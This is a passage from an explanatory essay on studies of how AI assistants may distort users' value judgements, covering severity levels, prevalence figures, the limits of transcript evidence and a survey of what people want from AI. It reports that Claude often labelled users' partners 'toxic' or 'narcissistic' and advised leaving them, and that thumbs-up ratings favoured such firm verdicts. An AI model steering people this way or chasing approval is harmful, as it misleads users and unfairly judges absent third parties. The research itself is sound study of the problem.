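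A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, this means how far the user hands moral decisions to the AI:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | She sometimes asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say |
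| Moderate | She regularly lets it decide what is right or wrong |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it |

These levels distinguish between a person who learns from a moral discussion and one who adopts the AI's verdict. They depend on who makes the judgement, so a user could change her mind completely and still be at the lowest level. This avoids treating all moral learning as harm. The researchers also don't count deference as harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to others in many situations.

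Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements. Distorted beliefs were the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assume, between 10,000 and 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted value judgements.

Problems were much more common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The figure was roughly 5% for conversations about society and culture, the category closest to Ana's question.

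In the moderate and severe cases involving value judgements, users almost always asked Claude to judge whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude often answered confidently, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and advising users to leave them. Users rarely pushed back. Steering of this kind is open and requested, but it risks giving the user a firm judgement of someone the AI knows only from her account.

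The ratings would probably miss the influence that Rahman and colleagues found, because the AI thinking partners in their study match the description of the lowest level almost exactly. Low rates in the Claude study therefore mean that few people hand their moral judgement to an AI outright, but they don't measure how many people an AI influences while helping them think.

Sharma and colleagues base their idea of help partly on Carl Rogers, and say that people have to discover their own values. Truax found that Rogers responded more warmly to some of his clients' discoveries than to others. Researchers could look for the same pattern in an AI by checking which of a user's remarks it praises or follows up.

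### What a transcript leaves out

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgement had clearly become distorted.

This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, as Sharma and colleagues point out, because a user would have had to recognise the problem and mention it in the same conversation. Suppose 1,000 people adopt an AI's verdict on a friend, and 200 of them later decide that the verdict was never their own. If only five of the 200 return to the same conversation to complain, the rate measured from transcripts will be 0.5%, even though 20% came to that conclusion. Both figures leave out people who never realise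 what happened.

Regret can also mislead in the other direction. Someone may send a message that says exactly what she thinks, get an angry reply and wish she hadn't sent it. Her complaint would look like evidence that the AI had distorted her action, even though the message was true to her values.

A transcript also usually doesn't show what the user thought before she opened the chat, whether she asked a friend afterwards, or what she believed a month later. It doesn't show what she would have concluded with a different AI or with none, either. Companies could learn some of this by running an experiment like the one proposed for the bus fares, with users who agree to take part.

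User ratings are a poor guide to whether a conversation helped someone form their own opinion. Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation. They also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, though it isn't clear whether the AI, its users or the people who give ratings had changed. Developers who train models on such ratings may be rewarding firm verdicts because people enjoy receiving them.

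### What people say they want from AI

People describe something rather different when asked for general principles. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who each wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. About 18% opposed an influential AI.

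The 18% figure is at best a rough guide to what the public thinks, because the respondents were all English-speaking online workers. They were not asked about influence, so the other 82% may not have thought of it. The category also combined objections to an AI that influences its users with objections to one that is biased, and a person could hold one without the other. Someone might, for example, welcome a forceful argument from an AI that treats all parties alike. Sorting the answers also took some judgement, and two people who did it independently agreed only moderately across the categories.

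Respondents who asked for truthfulness similarly disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some the inclusion of unpopular views. On the bus fares, the first group might want the company's accounts, the second a transport economist's conclusion, and the third an argument that buses should be free. If an AI gave everyone the same one of these answers, some people would consider it truthful and others would consider it slanted.

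Many respondents also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. OpenAI's rules on objectivity make the same distinction, which lets people who want a strong opinion ask for one. This helps people less if they haven't thought about what kind of influence they would accept. They get the company's default, and the company may learn little from their thumbs up about whether they would still want that default after seeing what it left out.
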